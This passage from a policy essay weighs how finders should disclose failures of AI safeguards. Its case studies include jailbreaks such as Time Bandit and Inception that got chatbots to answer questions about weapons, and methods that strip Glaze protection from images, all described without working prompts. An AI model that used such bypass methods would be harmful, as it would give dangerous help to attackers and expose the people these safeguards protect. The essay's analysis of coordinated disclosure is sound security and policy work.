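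A confidentiality agreement that lasts after the bypass is fixed goes further than preventing misuse requires. An old jailbreak may still work on another company's model or help someone devise a variant, which would justify keeping the prompt secret. But that is a weak reason to stop a researcher from saying, a year later, that the filter once failed.

Anthropic treats jailbreaks for cyberattacks differently. In July 2026 it opened a HackerOne program for people who find them in Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a finding without an NDA and publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Researchers may also report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Anthropic does not pay for these reports.

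Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. After Fable 5 was suspended, Anthropic had a strong incentive to show that it had a credible process for cyber jailbreaks. Professional custom may also have contributed, since each program resembles the field its testers come from. Security researchers expect to publish, whereas people who work on dangerous biology have generally been more secretive, as Shevlane and Dafoe note.

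Researchers outside the bounty programs have fewer options. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that these researchers have nowhere safe to take a jailbreak involving biological or chemical weapons, which slightly overstates the problem. In June 2025 Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page offered the public a form for universal jailbreaks on biological threats, and in 2026 the company still listed an email address for jailbreaks in general. Anthropic gave no timetable for repair or publication with either.

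### Objections to an embargo with no end

If a finder promises to wait for a fix, an operator can prevent publication forever by doing nothing. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. When he and Gleave published their essay ten months later, he had received only an automatic reply.

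Supporters of withholding can answer that publishing the prompt would have endangered strangers in order to punish SpaceXAI. A finder can apply pressure without revealing the method, as Barton-Cooper did when he named the company, described the kind of harm and revealed that nobody had answered. Such a disclosure tells attackers that a weakness exists, but they would still have to find it. It may put less pressure on the company than a working demonstration would, because outsiders cannot check the claim.

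Several existing rules leave a finder in the same position. In its main bounty for ordinary security flaws, Anthropic asks researchers to coordinate the timing of publication and tells them to disclose nothing until they have its written confirmation. If the confirmation never arrives, they have no date after which they may publish. When Anthropic reports flaws to other companies, however, it aims to publish when the deadline expires, even if they have not responded. Under the default rule in HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, a report can become public within 30 days if neither side objects, but only if it has been closed as "Resolved".

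A broad NDA may also prevent a finder from warning other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it legally unclear whether someone who submits a jailbreak to one bounty may report it to a second company whose model has the same weakness. The argument for withholding does not support this restriction. If the aim is to prevent misuse, every operator that can block the method should hear about it as soon as possible. Anthropic's cyber program shows that a company can allow finders to warn others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also agreed to share such information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but the public cannot see how much they share.

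Secrecy also hides safeguard failures from the public and policymakers. Developers like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing. If testers may never mention their successes, nobody outside the company can tell how often the filters fail or how quickly the company repairs them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower agreements that would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix, or after a reasonable period if no fix came, and could notify governments and other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would eventually like an independent clearinghouse to manage the process.

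Publishing a general account of a bypass without the prompt keeps most of the protection that withholding everything offers. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that ready-to-use code is most useful to people with little skill, while an underlying insight helps those who are already close to the discovery. Leaving out the prompt therefore denies the largest group of potential attackers what they need, though a general account may still give a skilled attacker a useful hint.

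Strict confidentiality can also discourage finders from reporting. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, has questioned why anyone would accept an NDA just to tell an organization about its own faults, especially when payment is uncertain. Many jailbreakers post their findings on X instead, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Anthropic has acknowledged that without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious finder might sell a jailbreak on the black market. Terms meant to keep jailbreaks private may therefore cause some to become public sooner, with no embargo.

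### What the law lets a finder do

A finder who wants to publish after months of silence may already have a legal problem because of the testing itself. Developers' usage policies generally forbid attempts to obtain harmful output, so the finder may have broken them before sending any report. The company could close the account or sue. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), found that no major developer of general-purpose models offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators.

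Researchers also face a risk from computer misuse law. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would stop using the act to prosecute good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. But Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that this "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Many jailbreaks fall outside the usual definition of a security vulnerability. The policy also does not stop companies from suing, and it does not apply in other countries.

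Companies can reduce these risks by offering a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against research that meets certain conditions. In January, HackerOne (2026) introduced one for AI. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorized work. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guide lists "safety bypasses" among the behaviors researchers may test, which clearly includes jailbreaks.

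The protection applies only where a company has adopted it, and only to AI systems that the company owns or controls. A finder who tries one jailbreak on three companies' models needs a promise from each. GitHub similarly warns researchers that its own safe harbor "cannot bind any third party". HackerOne's version also excludes research done in bad faith, such as for extortion, and adopting it does not widen the scope of a company's bounty. A company could therefore promise not to sue over a jailbreak and still decline to handle the report.

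Anthropic's policies show how uncertain a researcher's protection can be. Its former disclosure program, which Anthropic closed in May, included HackerOne's older safe harbor for conventional security research but excluded adversarial testing of Anthropic's models (Anthropic, 2026). The main bounty that replaced it also excludes jailbreaks. Under that bounty, Anthropic promises not to pursue researchers who, in its "sole determination", have made a good-faith effort to follow the policy. HackerOne advises against letting one side decide this alone. In May, the AI safe harbor field in the main bounty's HackerOne entry was blank, though this does not prove that Anthropic had rejected the safe harbor.

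Anthropic also requires reports to be unconditional and free of threats. Security researchers routinely name a deadline in their first report, as Project Zero does, but a company with sole discretion could interpret the deadline as a condition. A finder who then published without written confirmation would break one of the rules on which Anthropic's promise depends. A safe harbor with such terms protects testing and private reporting much better than it protects publication after the company fails to respond.

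HackerOne's announcement does not release researchers from a separate NDA. Someone who has signed one could face a breach-of-contract claim for publishing, even if the company had authorized every test. Researchers who want to be free to publish if an operator stops responding therefore have to decide whether to accept an NDA before they join a bounty, and refusing OpenAI's may mean giving up the chance of $50,000.

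## The case for warning users early when they depend on a broken tool

Some safeguards lead people to do things they would not otherwise do. An artist posts a painting because a program is supposed to stop AI models from learning its style, and a lecturer reports a student because a detector has marked an essay as machine-written. If either tool does not work, more people rely on it every day that the finder says nothing. The argument for early warning is that the finder should warn users before a fix exists, without waiting for a 90-day or even a 30-day deadline.

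The case for early warning holds only if users can act on the warning and some of the harm is hard to reverse. If all of the harm were easy to reverse, users could wait for the fix and repair the damage afterwards. The operator is usually best placed to warn its users, but if it does not answer reports, the finder has little reason to expect it to warn them.

The finder can still keep the bypass private and say only that the tool fails, how often and for whom.

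### Glaze and the artists who trusted it

A forger can copy an artist's style by training an existing image generator a little further on some of the artist's pictures, a step called fine-tuning. The generator can then produce new pictures in that style on request. Artists have lost commissions this way, according to the website of Glaze, a free program that University of Chicago researchers released in March 2023 to prevent such copying.

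Glaze makes small changes to a picture before the artist posts it. A glazed charcoal portrait still looks realistic to a person, but an AI model may register something closer to a Jackson Pollock, so a forger who trains a model on glazed pictures should get the wrong style. In the developers' own evaluation, *Glaze* (2023), 93% of the artists surveyed rated the protection as successful.

Doubts about Glaze arose early. In *We tested Glaze art cloaking*, Spawning, a group with a different approach to representing artists, reported that it had got past the tool in less than an hour and had shared its findings with the developers. Its test used eight works by Salvador Dalí and was not demanding. According to the Glaze website, the tool does little for styles that image generators already know, and Dalí's is probably one of them.

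Later that year another group published a method called IMPRESS, after giving the Glaze team its paper and code. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, replied that their own tests with that code had found several limitations in the method. An artist following this exchange would have had no easy way to judge which side was right.

### The 2024 test of three protection tools

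Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, used human judges to test Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on the work of ten artists. Five were historical, and five were living artists whose work was unlikely to appear much in the image generator's training data.

For each artist, the researchers protected 18 pictures and fine-tuned a generator on them, either directly or after applying one of four countermeasures. They also fine-tuned a generator on the artist's unprotected work. They then used each generator to make one picture of each of the same ten subjects. Five people recruited online compared the protected and unprotected versions of each picture, first for quality and then, in a separate study, for how well they captured the artist's style.

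The main measure was how often the judges preferred the picture made from protected art. If a tool worked perfectly, the figure would be close to 0%, because the forger would always get a worse picture. If the tool did nothing, the figure would be about 50%.

With the most effective countermeasure, the median across artists was above 40% for all three tools. The countermeasure worked about equally well on historical artists (42.2%) and living ones (43.5%), which answered an objection the Glaze team had made to IMPRESS. Even when the researchers did not try to get around the protection, the judges preferred 30% of the pictures made from glazed art, whereas the developers' original evaluation had implied at most 10%. After talking to the developers, Hönig and colleagues attributed the difference to small variations in how the two teams had set up the fine-tuning.

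The tools still gave some protection, since 40% is below 50%, and they protected some artists much more than others. But artists had no way to check how well they were protected.

Ten artists is a small sample, and the judges were not artists. Hönig and colleagues defended using non-artists as judges by arguing that ordinary people buy art, so a forgery that satisfies them can take away an artist's customers. They had wanted to recruit artists, but most of those they approached were reluctant to join a study that would show the limits of the tools, so the people a warning is meant to help may not welcome it.

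The researchers told the makers of all three tools before publishing so that the makers could decide what was best for their users, but did not say how far in advance. The Glaze team thanked them, reproduced part of the result and had a new version, 2.1, ready to download on the day it published its reply. Because the team responded, the case applies to unresponsive operators only by analogy. It is useful here because many users were no safer even though the operator cooperated.

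### Why a later fix does not protect pictures already copied

A software update protects people once they install it, but an update to Glaze cannot protect copies of a picture that a forger has already saved, because the protection is part of the picture. The artist can glaze the original again with the better version and replace the picture online, but the older file may survive in a web archive or on the forger's computer.

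The forger also has the advantage of acting after the artist, who has to choose a protection today that will withstand every method invented later, while the forger can keep the pictures and try again next year. Hönig and colleagues therefore thought the weakness was inherent in this kind of tool. Version 2.1 of Glaze resisted the methods they had studied, but it did nothing for art protected with earlier versions, and someone could still design an attack against the new version.

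A fix can't protect pictures that artists have already posted, and artists keep posting more during an embargo that is supposed to keep them safe until the fix arrives. Hönig and colleagues needed 18 pictures to imitate each artist. Someone who started using Glaze on the first day of a 90-day embargo and posted three pictures a week would have published more than twice that many by the end. An artist who knew about the flaw could post fewer pictures, or show new work only to clients.

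Hönig and colleagues argue that a tool that does not work may persuade artists that it is safe to release their work, leaving them worse off than if they had had no tool and been more careful. The tool's changes also slightly spoil the picture.

However, the same facts support an argument for secrecy. If nobody can repair the pictures already online, publishing a way to defeat the protection exposes them permanently, and their owners can do nothing with the warning. On this view, the finder should never publish the method.

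Most of the countermeasures Hönig and colleagues used relied on techniques that were older than the tools, so they thought forgers might have been getting past the protection from the start. That is plausible, but they had no direct evidence of it. More cautious researchers could have published the percentages and withheld the countermeasures. Artists would have learned nearly everything they needed, though the Glaze team's dispute with the IMPRESS researchers suggests that a bare claim of failure might not have convinced them.

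### What the Glaze team replied

In its reply about Glaze, the Chicago team accepted that the most effective countermeasure significantly affected version 1 and had some effect on version 2.0. It objected that the countermeasure often damaged the picture, especially faces and heavily textured work, so a forger who removed more of the protection also lost more of the style. The team later added results from the researchers' own code and acknowledged that the code produced better pictures than its own first attempt to reproduce the method.

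The larger disagreement was about whether imperfect protection is worth having. The team took the paper to mean that nobody should release a protective tool that might one day fail. It replied that antivirus scanners, firewalls and spam filters all fail sometimes and are still valuable. It also argued that artists are harmed every day, and that most of them understand they will have to update their tools and glaze their pictures again.

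This overstates what Hönig and colleagues claimed. Their point was narrower: artists could end up worse off if a tool made them less careful, which depends on what artists believe. The comparison with spam filters also leaves out saved copies. Once a spam filter improves, spammers cannot resend last year's messages under the old rules, but a forger can still use saved copies of last year's pictures.

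The team was right, though, that a warning can also do harm. An artist who hears only that Glaze is broken may stop using it and keep posting, losing its protection against forgers who don't try to bypass it. A good warning would tell artists to be more careful about what they post rather than simply to delete the program.

Glaze's users could already read on its website that the tool is not a permanent solution and that a future method could leave previously protected art vulnerable. That general warning is less useful than a report that such a method exists. An artist can reasonably accept that a tool may fail someday and still want to know when it has failed.

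### LightShed

A year later the same problem came up on a larger scale. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) presented LightShed, a method that identifies protected pictures and removes the protection. They tested it on several tools, including Glaze and its companion program Nightshade, which is designed to corrupt any model trained on pictures treated with it. LightShed identified 99.98% of the pictures treated with Nightshade and never mistook an untreated picture for a treated one.

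The researchers announced their results in June 2025, about two months before presenting the paper at a conference, and said they wanted artists to know that artists were still at risk. By then people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade nearly nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge. Downloads are a poor measure of harm, because one artist may download several versions and most artists may never have their style copied. Nobody has counted the people whose styles were copied from pictures they believed were safe, so even in the best-studied case we don't know how much harm came from relying on the tools.

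Compared with Hönig and colleagues, Foerster and colleagues kept the warning more separate from the method. Their paper describes how LightShed works, but the project page offers the code only for research and by email request, so unskilled forgers cannot simply download it.

The announcement did not mention any advance notice to the Chicago team, so there is no record of how long any embargo lasted. Shawn Shan, who led the work on both tools, responded in MIT Technology Review in July 2025. He said that the tools were a deterrent and that most artists understood them to be a temporary solution.

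Later research has not improved the outlook for artists. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) warned that advances in image generation were undermining this whole family of protections and would probably keep doing so. Its researchers also told the makers of the affected tools. If no lasting fix is expected, waiting for one before telling artists would mean never telling them.

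### Detectors that accuse the wrong people

A detector can wrongly flag something, for example by marking a student's own essay as machine-written, or it can miss something it should have caught. These two errors harm different people, and publishing them has different effects.

In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average the detectors wrongly marked 61% of the essays as AI-generated, but they made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors tended to treat simple, predictable wording as a sign of machine writing, and people often write that way in a second language.

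The best detectors of AI writing have improved a great deal. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas (2025) compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one on texts of many kinds and lengths. Pangram, one of the commercial detectors, had error rates close to zero, both for flagging human writing as AI and for missing AI writing. It was also the only one that could keep false accusations to 0.5% or less without losing overall accuracy. The open-source detector did worst.

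Even with a false positive rate of 0.5%, a university that checked 100,000 honest essays would wrongly flag 500 of them. The differences between products matter more, because a lecturer who hears that "AI detectors work now" may be using one that doesn't. A useful warning therefore has to name the product and, if possible, the kind of writing it misjudges.

In October 2025, Australia's ABC News reported that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university said the figures were substantially overstated, but confirmed that it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation. It had stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025.

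A dismissed case isn't always a detector error, because the university may have lacked proof. But an investigation can harm even a student who is cleared, and improving the detector later doesn't undo that harm. One nursing student told ABC News that it took six months to clear her name. During that time her transcript read "results withheld", which she believed contributed to her not getting a graduate job.

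Publishing a false-accusation rate barely helps people who want to cheat, because knowing that some honest essays get flagged does not help them disguise a dishonest one. At most, a guilty student could cite the figure in their defense. Publication does help students facing a hearing and lecturers deciding how far to trust a score. An embargo on this kind of flaw is therefore hard to justify, whether or not the operator has replied.

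Australian Catholic University switched its detector off, but universities that don't want to do that can often adjust theirs. Most detectors give each text a score and flag it if the score is above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold immediately reduces false accusations but lets more machine-written text through.

Missed detections are harder to disclose safely than false accusations. If a finder publishes the kind of text that gets past a detector, cheats can produce more of it. Publishing only the detector's miss rate helps cheats less, and lecturers can still learn from it that a clean result proves little. A finder who has discovered both kinds of error in one product could reasonably report the false accusations straight away and hold back the details of the misses.

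### Nikon's image authentication

A failure at the camera maker Nikon in 2025 resembled a missed detection. On August 27, Nikon released new software for its Z6III camera, including a service meant to make images more credible (Nikon, 2025). The service used C2PA, an industry standard for attaching a signed record of origin to a picture. An editor can check a photograph's signature to see whether the image came from a real camera or, perhaps, an image generator.

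One week later, on September 3, the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera could sign pictures it had not taken. He published his findings the same day on the forums of the photography site DPReview. That evening he linked to them in FM Forums' *Z6III Firmware 2.00 now available* (2025), a discussion among Nikon users. By then, DPReview had put an article on its front page.

Nikon seems to have had no private warning. When another forum member wondered whether the company knew, Horshack answered that journalists from DPReview and PetaPixel had contacted it while writing their articles. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported on September 4 that Nikon said it was investigating. Nikon had suspended the service by the next day.

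Nikon responded within about two days of publication, but nobody had contacted it privately beforehand, so the case is not evidence that early publication works on a company that ignores reports. Nikon might have acted just as quickly on a private email, which shows that a finder can be wrong to assume that a company needs public pressure.

Publication had a drawback here, because Horshack had explained how to repeat what he had done. Suspending the service stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates, the digital credentials a camera needs to sign pictures, but cameras that already had one could still sign as long as their owners did not connect them to Nikon's servers. On September 12, a week after the suspension, Horshack got his own camera to sign an entirely AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airplane.

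On September 19 Nikon emailed everyone registered for the service that it was revoking every certificate issued so far. But according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the available tools for checking pictures did not look for revoked certificates by default, so they still accepted the forged signatures unless the user changed a setting. Nikon did not control those tools. Horshack asked the developers of one to change the default, and said that Nikon had done everything it could.

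The email went to camera owners, but an editor who checks other people's photographs may never have bought a Nikon. The people at risk when this kind of safeguard fails are often not customers, so the operator may be unable to contact them. Press coverage can reach them, which is a reason for a public warning even when the operator is cooperating fully.

The timing also kept the harm small. The service was a week old and still officially a trial version, so probably few newsrooms had built it into their routines. One forum member was glad that Horshack had exposed the flaw before people relied on it. A warning about Glaze in its first week would have had a similar advantage over one that came more than a year later.

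### Shane Jones and DALL-E 3

With filters, a warning is much less likely to lead to any protection. In late 2023 Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, concluded he had found a way past the safeguards of DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator at the time. Microsoft used DALL-E 3 in its own image tool, later named Copilot Designer. Jones reported the problem on December 1, and Microsoft told him to take it to OpenAI.

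Jones told CNBC that he did not hear back from OpenAI. Thirteen days after his first report, on December 14, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3. Microsoft's lawyers told him to take the letter down, and he did.

In late January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across social media. The news site 404 Media traced them to an online group whose members had used Microsoft's image tool. On January 30, Jones wrote to members of Congress and the attorney general of Washington State, describing his reports and Microsoft's demand that he delete his earlier letter.

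OpenAI then told the news site GeekWire that it had investigated the report immediately after receiving it on December 1 and found that the technique did not bypass its safety systems. Microsoft told GeekWire that its own teams had reached the same conclusion about its products, and that it had wanted to test his findings before he raised them in public.

If that account is right, OpenAI had looked into the report and rejected it before Jones published anything, but he had no way of knowing. A short reply explaining the result might have led him to send more evidence, dispute a specific finding, or drop the claim. Instead, the public heard an engineer say the safeguards had failed and two companies say they had not, and could not check either claim.

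On March 6, 96 days after his first report, Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and to Microsoft's board. His complaint was now that Copilot Designer produced violent and sexual images in response to ordinary requests, without any bypass, and CNBC reproduced some of his examples. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards. Failing that, he asked for a clear warning and a change to the app's rating in Google's store, which described it as suitable for everyone.

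Two days later CNBC found that Microsoft had blocked several of the requests in its story, although the tool still produced violent images for others. The speed of the change suggests that the publicity prompted it. Microsoft said only that it was continuously adjusting its controls.

Jones's request about the age rating fits the case for early warning well. A parent who learns that an app rated for everyone produces violent pictures can delete it immediately, and the warning need not explain how to defeat a filter. A woman whose face appears in a fake sexual image has no similar way to protect herself once warned. Publicity helps her only if it makes the operator act, and it could make things worse if it attracts more people who want such images.

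The table shows the notice and the response in each case. The only complete failure to reply was OpenAI's to Jones, but OpenAI says it was working on the report.

| Case | Who relied on the tool | Did the operator answer? | Days from private report to publication | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, 2024 | Artists posting work online | The Glaze team did | Not stated, though the makers had advance notice | Glaze 2.1, which did not help pictures already copied |
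| LightShed, 2025 | Artists using Glaze or Nightshade | In public, after the announcement | No private report on record | Shan defended the tools as a deterrent |
| AI-text detectors, 2023 to 2025 | Lecturers, and the students they assessed | No private report on record | No private report on record | One university dropped its detector |
| Nikon Z6III, 2025 | Editors, viewers and photographers | Yes, within a day of publication | 0, with no private report apparent | Service suspended in 2 days, certificates revoked in 16 |
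| DALL-E 3 and Copilot Designer, 2023 to 2024 | Parents, and people whom users might depict | Microsoft did; Jones says OpenAI did not | 13 to the open letter, 96 to the letter to the FTC | Microsoft blocked some requests after press coverage |

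## The case for giving the decision to an outside coordinator

Shane Jones said that DALL-E 3's safeguards had failed, OpenAI said they had not, and nobody outside the companies could tell who was right. A coordinator could have tested the claim. In *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, CERT/CC offers independent testing when a finder and a company disagree about whether a flaw exists or how serious it is. It also offers help when a finder can't reach the company or suspects that several companies have the same flaw.

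Supporters of coordination argue that neither the finder of a flaw nor the operator should set the publication date alone. Finders get credit when they publish, so they may publish too early or reveal too much. Operators avoid embarrassment as long as the flaw stays private, so they may keep asking for more time. A coordinator has less to gain from early publication or from delay. AI companies accept some of this reasoning when they are the finders. Anthropic aims to involve a coordinator after 15 days without a reply, and OpenAI reserves the right to send a report to a coordinator "in addition to, or instead of, the vendor".

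### How CERT/CC handles a company that does not reply

A finder asks for help through an online form, and CERT/CC typically responds within 24 to 48 hours. Its staff check the report and decide whether to take the case. If they take it, they try to contact the company and normally plan to publish 45 days after the first attempt, whether or not anyone answers.

If the company stays silent, CERT/CC tries to warn downstream vendors, which are companies that build the product into their own. It then sends the silent company a reminder and publishes an advisory called a vulnerability note. For a chatbot, a downstream vendor might be a tutoring service that uses the same model and could add its own filter.

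CERT/CC usually shows the finder and the company a draft one to two weeks before publication. A company that disagrees can send a statement, which CERT/CC will post even if it contradicts CERT/CC's own assessment.

A finder who submits a report agrees that CERT/CC has the final say over what appears on its site, so CERT/CC can publish over a company's objections. But the finder still owns the information and may publish it elsewhere at any time, so CERT/CC cannot hold the finder to an embargo.

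The coordinator may also turn the case down. CERT/CC scores each report for severity, based partly on how widely the product is used, and generally declines those with low scores. It gives low priority to reports without a working demonstration, and sometimes declines good reports because it lacks the staff. These criteria could exclude some serious safeguard flaws, such as one in a small company's image generator that has few users but lets them do great harm to the people they depict.

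When CERT/CC turns down a finder's report, it advises the finder to try the company again. If that fails, the finder may publish enough for users to understand the problem and protect themselves, preferably without a full demonstration that others could misuse.

### Time Bandit

In November 2024 David Kuszmar, a freelance security researcher, discovered the ChatGPT jailbreak known as Time Bandit. It got the model to answer questions about weapons, nuclear topics and malware that it should have refused. The news site BleepingComputer interviewed him about his attempts to report the jailbreak, and DigitPatrox's *Time Bandit ChatGPT jailbreak bypasses safeguards on sensitive topics* reproduces the BleepingComputer article.

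Kuszmar contacted OpenAI but could not reach anyone who would take the report. He was referred to Bugcrowd, which runs OpenAI's bounty program, but thought the material was too sensitive to give to a third party. Bugcrowd might not have helped anyway because, as the trade publication SC Media pointed out, OpenAI had excluded jailbreaks from the program when it opened in April 2023.

Kuszmar then tried CISA, the FBI and other government agencies. None helped, and heise online's *ChatGPT* reported that they had shown no interest. In December BleepingComputer wrote to OpenAI on his behalf and got no answer either. Its journalists suggested VINCE, the website where CERT/CC receives reports and discusses them with companies. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on December 16, two to seven weeks after Kuszmar's discovery, and this time OpenAI responded.

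Kuszmar described those weeks as "Horror. Dismay. Disbelief." Someone in that state would find it hard to decide calmly when to publish and how much, which is another reason to give the decision to an outside coordinator.

CERT/CC's staff reproduced the jailbreak several times. On January 30, 2025, 45 days after notifying OpenAI, they published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability* (2025). They wrote that OpenAI had mitigated the flaw, and quoted a spokesperson thanking the finder. But BleepingComputer had found a day earlier that the jailbreak still worked, despite some new countermeasures. OpenAI told the site that it was still making improvements but could not commit to a date for a complete fix.

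The coordinator CERT/CC got through to OpenAI after the finder and a news site had both failed. This is only one case, and OpenAI may also have known that journalists were preparing a story. CERT/CC did not get a complete fix by its deadline, and its note described the jailbreak in general terms while the jailbreak still worked. Even with a coordinator, someone had to choose between publishing an unfixed flaw and waiting longer.

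### Inception

Kuszmar also reported a jailbreak called Inception, which worked on services from several companies. Another finder, Jacob Liddle, reported a different one that worked on nearly all the same services. CERT/CC covered both in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 25, 2025). It considered each jailbreak low in severity on its own, but more dangerous because the same flaw affected so many services.

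The note includes a record of each company's response. It has seven entries.

| Company | Date notified in 2025 | Days until publication | Recorded response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | March 6 | 50 | Statement dated March 27; "Not Affected" by Inception |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI | March 6 | 50 | No statement |
| Meta | March 18 | 38 | No statement |
| X | April 8 | 17 | No statement |

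Only one of the seven companies answered, and it denied being affected in its entry. The other six have no statement on record. CERT/CC also named Microsoft's Copilot as affected by both jailbreaks, but Microsoft has no entry, so the record does not show whether anyone notified it.

DeepSeek's "Not Affected" response disputed what kind of problem this was more than whether the jailbreak worked. The company called the finding a traditional jailbreak, not a vulnerability in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. CERT/CC still listed DeepSeek as affected and printed the company's statement in the same note, so readers could see the disagreement, which they could not do in Jones's case.

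The six blank entries are weak evidence that six companies ignored the report. CERT/CC wrote in the same note that various affected companies had provided statements and changed their services. Similarly, OpenAI's entry in the Time Bandit record shows no statement, even though CERT/CC quoted an OpenAI spokesperson. The entries probably count only formal statements, and companies may have replied in other ways. These records therefore probably understate how often AI companies respond.

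The dates also show the difficulty of setting a deadline for a flaw that several companies share. CERT/CC published on one date for everybody, so X had 17 days' notice and most of the others had 50. Giving each company a full 45 days from its own notification would have delayed publication until May 23, leaving users of the other services uninformed for another four weeks.

### FLARE-AI and the single report

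Finders can reduce such gaps by notifying every company on the same day, but that takes a lot of work. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimated in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more. FLARE-AI, which they helped build, replaces those forms with one.

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing or proposed reporting systems run by AI developers, coordinators and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports, eight shared reports with other organizations, and nine offered a way to make them public. The number of questions ranged from seven on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on a form run by MITRE.

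Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and CERT/CC. Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found. Finders wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted enough detail to act on. As a compromise, the form has six required questions and up to 30 in total, depending on earlier answers.

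Recipients said they needed to know whether a finder had already published or planned to do so soon. Of the 12 systems, only CERT/CC's and Google's included this question. FLARE-AI's report format has a place for the finder's publication plans and timing, so a finder can give every recipient the same deadline from the start.

When the finder names a model, the software suggests its developer and other suitable recipients, such as coordinators and incident databases. The finder chooses among them, or downloads the report and sends it independently. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads Carnegie Mellon's AI incident team and advised the project, told the university that a finder may spot a problem in one model without checking whether other companies' products share it. CERT/CC's staff can check this once they have the report.

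FLARE-AI does not decide when anyone should publish, and it leaves coordination to bodies such as CERT/CC. According to Myers in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, members of the team had earlier discussed piloting a "Disclosure Coordination Center" with partners. In July 2026 FLARE-AI was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations, and its developers had not yet measured whether it led to more reports or faster fixes.

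### The clearinghouse proposal

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further and create an independent organization to handle only flaws in AI models. It would accept reports all year from outside researchers and ordinary users after verifying their identities. Submitters would sign the same narrower confidentiality agreements that Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend for existing bounties.

The clearinghouse would grade every jailbreak on one scale, with outside specialists checking whether the harmful answers were accurate. Each developer now grades reports about its own models, often by unpublished criteria, and has an incentive to choose a low grade. Anthropic has worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for cyber jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome this but want a standard that no single company controls.

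The clearinghouse would tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies about a jailbreak at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable attempt at a fix. It could also host collections of jailbreaks for companies to train their filters on, so that a finding about one model would help protect the others. When the embargo ended, the clearinghouse would help the finder publish and would pay them a bounty from money the developers had contributed. It would also publish figures for each model on how often people found jailbreaks, how serious they were and how long the developer took to fix them.

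Those figures would be valuable even if the clearinghouse never published details of any jailbreak. Parents or employers choosing a chatbot can do little with a technical report, but they could compare two companies' repair times.

The proposal is vague about what happens when a developer does nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in one place that publication would follow a fix, and in another that it would follow the end of the embargo. If publication has to wait for a fix, a developer can still prevent it by doing nothing. The clearinghouse would need to set an end date for each embargo and keep to it, as CERT/CC generally does.

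### Whether a coordinator can get anything fixed

No coordinator can make a company repair its model. CERT/CC can write to OpenAI, send reminders and publish, but a determined finder can do the same. If a company has decided that jailbreaks are not worth fixing, a letter from a coordinator may not change that decision.

Coordinators have better contacts and more credibility. They can reach a company that has overlooked an unknown researcher's email, as Time Bandit suggests, and their tests make the finding harder to dismiss. Barton-Cooper received only an automatic reply from SpaceXAI, and CERT/CC might at least have found out whether anyone had read his report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also think a clearinghouse could give regulators a basis for mandatory repair deadlines. The power to impose those deadlines would come from a law that does not yet exist, and the clearinghouse would only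 supply the evidence.

A coordinator helps most when the company has missed or misunderstood a report, and much less when the company has read it and chosen to do nothing. Since a finder usually can't tell which has happened, it makes sense to try a coordinator once, as long as the publication date doesn't change.

### Judging and storing dangerous answers

CERT/CC's staff could confirm that ChatGPT answered questions it should have refused. Judging whether instructions for making a nerve agent would work requires different expertise, and in some fields the correct answer may be secret. A coordinator without such experts might delay publication over instructions that are wrong and harmless, or publish too much about a jailbreak that gives real help.

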